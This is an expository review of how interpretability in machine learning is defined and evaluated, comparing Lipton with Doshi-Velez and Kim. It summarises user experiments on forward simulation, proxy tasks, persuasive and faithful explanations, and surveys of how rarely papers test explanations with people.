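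All three results can be accurate, since they support different claims. But a hospital that wants doctors to catch dangerous errors needs the third. If it relied on the rule count, it would choose the model in which doctors are less likely to notice this error. Doshi-Velez and Kim could say that the rule count is a poor proxy for this task, and that the lay experiment left out an essential part of the task, the medical knowledge that makes the rule look odd. Lipton could say that the short list is easier to take in as a whole but less decomposable. Even the test with doctors covers only one error. If a mistake arose from the way several rules interact, doctors might find it more easily in the short list.

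### Predicting a model and correcting it

Real experiments have produced similar disagreements. In work first released in 2018, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They asked lay people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for almost all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

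The first experiment split 1,250 participants about evenly among these four groups and a fifth that had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 more. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last apartment was invented and had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. Both models overpriced it because they added $350,000 for each bathroom. The version published in 2021 gives these averages.

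| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction (ten ordinary apartments) | Own estimate for the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights shown | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight inputs, weights shown | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

The two-input model with visible weights did much better than the others on forward simulation. But people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. On the ordinary apartments, having a model reduced the average error in people's own estimates from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000, with no significant difference among the four presentations.

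The results for the eight-input model are also relevant to Lipton's use of "directly". Participants who saw the model's weights were the worst at guessing its predictions, even though the model seems simulatable because each prediction takes only eight multiplications and some addition.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. People who could not see the weights apparently assumed that the model would account for the layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. This made them worse at simulating the model, but their low guesses may have drawn their own estimates of the price towards a more sensible figure.

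The later experiments suggest that the harm depends on the procedure. It appeared again when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels, but not among 1,000 people who made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the last experiment, with 800 people, but essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights helped the researchers work out which apartments the model would overprice. Lay people estimating prices and experts looking for flaws may need different things from the same model.

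### Proxy tasks and real decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a real decision more directly. Participants saw 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the plates, the explanation was four pictures of similar plates, and for the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

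In the simplified task, a form of forward simulation, participants predicted what the AI would decide. The 183 people in the analysis were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar plates.

In the other experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves. The analysis covered 102 people, of whom 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations and 65 saw both types of explanation. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. This time 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time if the explanation showed similar plates and 48% of the time if it listed ingredients.

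Forward simulation therefore did not reveal a difference that mattered in the real decision. Preferences reversed between the two tasks, and in the real one most people preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the simplified task forced people to study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions could save effort by accepting the recommendation. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

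The decision task was only partly realistic, since the AI was simulated and participants had nothing at stake in their answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI, found that about a third of these simulated the AI and most used novices. It warns that such studies may not represent real situations.

### Persuasive and faithful explanations

Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any prediction, which makes Lipton's warning about plausible explanations more pressing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether people earned more than a certain income, or whether students would pass a course, and explain its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of the 320 participants then saw 20 cases,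 either with the predictions alone or with predictions and one style of explanation.

The explanations made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change how often participants were right. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may also have made it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones. The experiment shows that an explanation can influence people without helping them, though it did not measure whether the explanations were faithful.

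In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of faithfulness and asked whether faithfulness scores correspond to what people understand. Researchers usually score faithfulness without participants, for example by removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the model's predictions get worse, so the score is a functionally grounded proxy.

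They invented the data and the classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each input determined the output. Their 200 participants saw line graphs with a highlighted region and predicted whether the classifier would put each graph in class A or B. The highlighting overlapped with the part that mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. The graphs had no real-world meaning, so prior knowledge couldn't help.

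People predicted less accurately at 70% faithfulness than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Forward simulation can therefore detect a seriously unfaithful explanation, as expected if the model's behaviour determines the right answers. However, raising a faithfulness score by a few points may not help anyone.

Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted the AI's output well above chance. When Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used, some of the participants who had predicted accurately described the wrong pattern, so success at forward simulation does not prove that someone knows the model's reasons. Participants' ratings of their own experience were a still weaker guide. They correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which users outside a laboratory usually cannot check.

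## How later papers cite the two together

Researchers who write that nobody agrees on what interpretability means can cite both Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim in support. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) do so accurately in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, writing that both papers responded to a lack of consensus and rigour about the field's definition, aims and practices, and tried to clarify all three. They concentrate on practices themselves, asking researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute. They are less exact when they list Doshi-Velez and Kim beside two experimental studies as examples of how to evaluate whether explanations help people, because Doshi-Velez and Kim described possible experiments but did not run any.

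The statement about consensus is incomplete without the definition of interpretability that Doshi-Velez and Kim then proposed, the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human. Some papers include both. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) says there is no universally agreed definition, quotes Doshi-Velez and Kim's as a common one, and then develops a more specific definition for actuaries. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) do much the same in a footnote to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They cite Lipton for a different point, that researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, although his main complaint was almost the reverse, that researchers use one word for several ideas.

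*Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) also starts from the lack of an agreed definition, but attributes a single definition to both papers. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can grasp the causal relationships or functional principles behind a model's decisions, with an emphasis on how the model works as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition mentions neither causes nor functional principles. They list causality among the separate properties that interpretability can help people check, and they count knowing the reasons for a single decision as a form of interpretability. The attribution is even less accurate for Lipton, because he argued that the word has no single meaning. The definition resembles what he called transparency and leaves out post-hoc explanations.

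### Dividing the work between them

Other authors cite Lipton for the kinds of interpretability and Doshi-Velez and Kim for the kinds of evaluation. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) do this in *XALIGN*, which describes an interface for comparing explanations of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). The interface shows rules extracted from the trees next to scores from LIME and two versions of SHAP, so users can see where the explanations disagree.

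Kathirgamanathan and colleagues correctly credit Lipton with the distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim with the three kinds of evaluation. Their paper also attributes to Lipton the point that optimizing for either transparency or post-hoc explanation does not guarantee the other. That follows from his taxonomy, but he stressed a different danger, that explanations optimized to please people could be misleading. Like many brief summaries, theirs mentions Doshi-Velez and Kim's complaint that interpretability lacks a definition but leaves out the definition they offered.

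Three specialists tried the interface, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues call this evaluation closest to application-grounded because experts were interpreting explanations on real data. The specialists found the interface useful for identifying influential inputs and for avoiding too much trust in predictions. However, application-grounded evaluation as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it measures how well experts do their job, and three people's opinions of a tool are weak evidence of that.

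This division also hides how much the two papers overlap, since Lipton asked for evidence too, and Doshi-Velez and Kim also discussed how explanations differ.

### From critique to diagnostic tools

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) build a research programme on Lipton's critique. Their article, *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics*, appeared in *ACM Queue*, which had published Lipton's article three years earlier. They cite Lipton for the criticism that researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability vary widely and may not fit the methods they propose. They also cite Doshi-Velez and Kim and use their names for the three kinds of evaluation.

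Chen and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation method as a diagnostic tool, rather than present it as a complete solution to a vague problem such as "trust". An explanation method might reveal one kind of fault in a model without making the whole model understandable, just as an X-ray can reveal a broken bone without giving a doctor a broad understanding of the patient's health.

They sort existing methods into eight groups by the technical question each is used to answer, such as which inputs most affected a prediction or what small change would reverse it. They also list broad uses, such as debugging, which researchers and users must narrow down to specific problems. They argue that the field mostly lacks evidence about which methods help with which problems. To gather it, they propose a three-step process, which they illustrate with an imaginary model that detects objects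 in photographs.

1. **Define the problem.** A data scientist wants to debug the model. After talking to a researcher, she settles on a narrower question, which is whether the model detects tennis rackets partly by noticing that a person is present.
2. **Choose methods.** The team picks a method that finds which patches of the image would have to change for the model to stop detecting a racket. For comparison, they also pick Grad-CAM, an existing method that highlights influential parts of an image.
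3. **Evaluate them.** The team first checks that each method meets its own technical objective. They then create data sets with and without an artificial link between two objects, so they can tell which models have learned to rely on the wrong object, and calculate how strongly the explanations highlight it. Finally, they test whether data scientists can use the explanations to identify the faulty models.

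The first step makes people say what they want from an explanation, as Lipton asked. The final test, with data scientists, is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation. The calculation before it doesn't fit neatly into their taxonomy, because it involves no participants but imitates the real task much more closely than a count of rules would.

Chen and colleagues use "functionally grounded" more narrowly than Doshi-Velez and Kim did. They apply it to tests of faithfulness, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples included sparsity, meaning how few inputs or other components a model uses. A sparse model may be easier to read, but sparsity doesn't show whether an explanation of the model is faithful. Chen and colleagues still keep the most important condition on such tests, writing that a good score is not conclusive evidence of usefulness until somebody has established a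 direct link between the score and the intended use.

### Scores without validation

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and sorted the automatic metrics they found into 41 groups. They cite Doshi-Velez and Kim, among others, as saying that such metrics save time and money because they require no experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim did mention this advantage, but they also preferred proxies that had already been validated, and the passage citing them leaves this out.

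Dembinsky and colleagues also credit Doshi-Velez and Kim with two kinds of evaluation instead of three. They put all tests with people, lay or expert, under "human-grounded" and drop application-grounded evaluation as a separate category. This hides the possibility that results on a simplified task will differ from results on the real one, as they did for Buçinca and colleagues.

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues also cites both papers for the claim that human evaluation is prone to confirmation bias, especially when a system's developers carry it out. This citation is harder to justify, because Doshi-Velez and Kim never mention confirmation bias. The closest they come is criticizing researchers who expect to know interpretability when they see it.

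The review does give a good reason not to judge faithfulness by asking people. When a heatmap highlights an unexpected part of an image, a person cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong or the model really relied on that part. Human approval is therefore a poor standard when researchers claim only that an explanation is faithful. But if they infer from a good score that the explanation will help somebody, they need to test that with people.

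Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) want to make that validation routine. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, they propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers validate an automated metric as a proxy for how well people perform a specific task. They cite Doshi-Velez and Kim but not Lipton, and contrast their proposal with traditional functionally grounded metrics, which they say assume that properties such as sparsity are desirable everywhere.

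Doshi-Velez and Kim did not make that assumption. They already wanted researchers to validate proxies, and the first open problem they listed was which proxies are best for which real-world applications. Moshkovitz and colleagues require stricter validation. Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept a human-grounded experiment as support for a whole class of models, so the experiment in which Slack and colleagues asked people to run models themselves might be enough to justify using the number of operations as a proxy. Moshkovitz and colleagues would also want evidence that this number predicts success at the task in question, such as catching a model's medical errors.

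This change is sensible because results can differ so much between tasks, but it only makes an existing request more demanding. Moshkovitz and colleagues present it as a less expensive complement to testing with people, which they still consider necessary. Their data come from surveys of papers and practitioners, so they have not yet shown how well the approach works for a particular metric.

### Judging explanations by the actions they lead to

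*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the 2017 paper. It cites Lipton for the point that "interpretability" is an overloaded term and for his distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation. It cites Doshi-Velez and Kim for the argument that, without clear criteria, researchers may favour intuitively appealing methods over useful ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not put it that way, but it is a reasonable reading of their criticism of first impressions.

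Orgad and colleagues call research actionable if its findings inform decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. They judge actionability by how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they have tested its effects. They say their approach differs from Doshi-Velez and Kim's in focusing on specific decisions and interventions. The difference is small when an explanation is meant to help someone do a job, because Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation already tests whether it does.

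It is larger when developers use what they learn to change the model, for example by editing its weights to remove an unwanted behaviour. Success then depends on how the edited model behaves, and no user has to understand an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests with people all involve somebody using or judging an explanation.

Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability methods to be tested against methods that require no interpretation. If researchers use what they know about a language model's internals to make it refuse harmful requests, they should show that this works better than rewriting the prompt or giving the model extra training. Researchers can use Doshi-Velez and Kim's baseline, explanations written by people, to judge how good an explanation is, but not whether the problem needed one.

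### How often researchers test explanations with people

Suh and colleagues did the largest count of papers with human testing. With a librarian's help, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people assessed each paper. They excluded 16 as off topic and found some form of human evaluation in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

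This is probably an undercount. The second search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "experiment" or "feedback", but it did not include "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". The researchers did not assess the 18,001 papers that the search left out. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be only 7%.

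Other surveys used smaller collections. Suh and colleagues cite surveys by Miller and colleagues and by Nauta and colleagues, and Moshkovitz and colleagues conducted their own.

| Survey | Papers | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (2017) | 23 from a workshop on explainable AI | None |
| Nauta and colleagues (2023) | 300 from leading AI conferences | About 20% |
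| Suh and colleagues (2025) | 18,254 from Scopus | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026) | 617 from three machine learning conferences | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the 11% is approximate. They also found that 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness. They note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which their survey did not include.

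The surveys differ too much in their methods and the papers they covered to show whether human testing has become more common since 2017. A paper without participants also does not necessarily go against Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice, because they did not ask for a new experiment to support every claim. The 237 papers that Suh and colleagues assessed are more revealing because they were chosen for language that suggested human involvement, yet 109 of them (46%) contained no human evaluation.

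Some of the 128 papers that did test with people provided little evidence. Many asked participants only whether they found something explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously flawed. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. In a separate survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 34 researchers and practitioners described a recent project that used explanations. Only four had run a user study, and 15 said not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem.

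Citing a paper that calls for human testing may not make researchers much more likely to do it. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected, 11 cited Miller and colleagues, who had criticized the lack of such tests. Six of the 11 included a human evaluation, about the same proportion as in the whole group.
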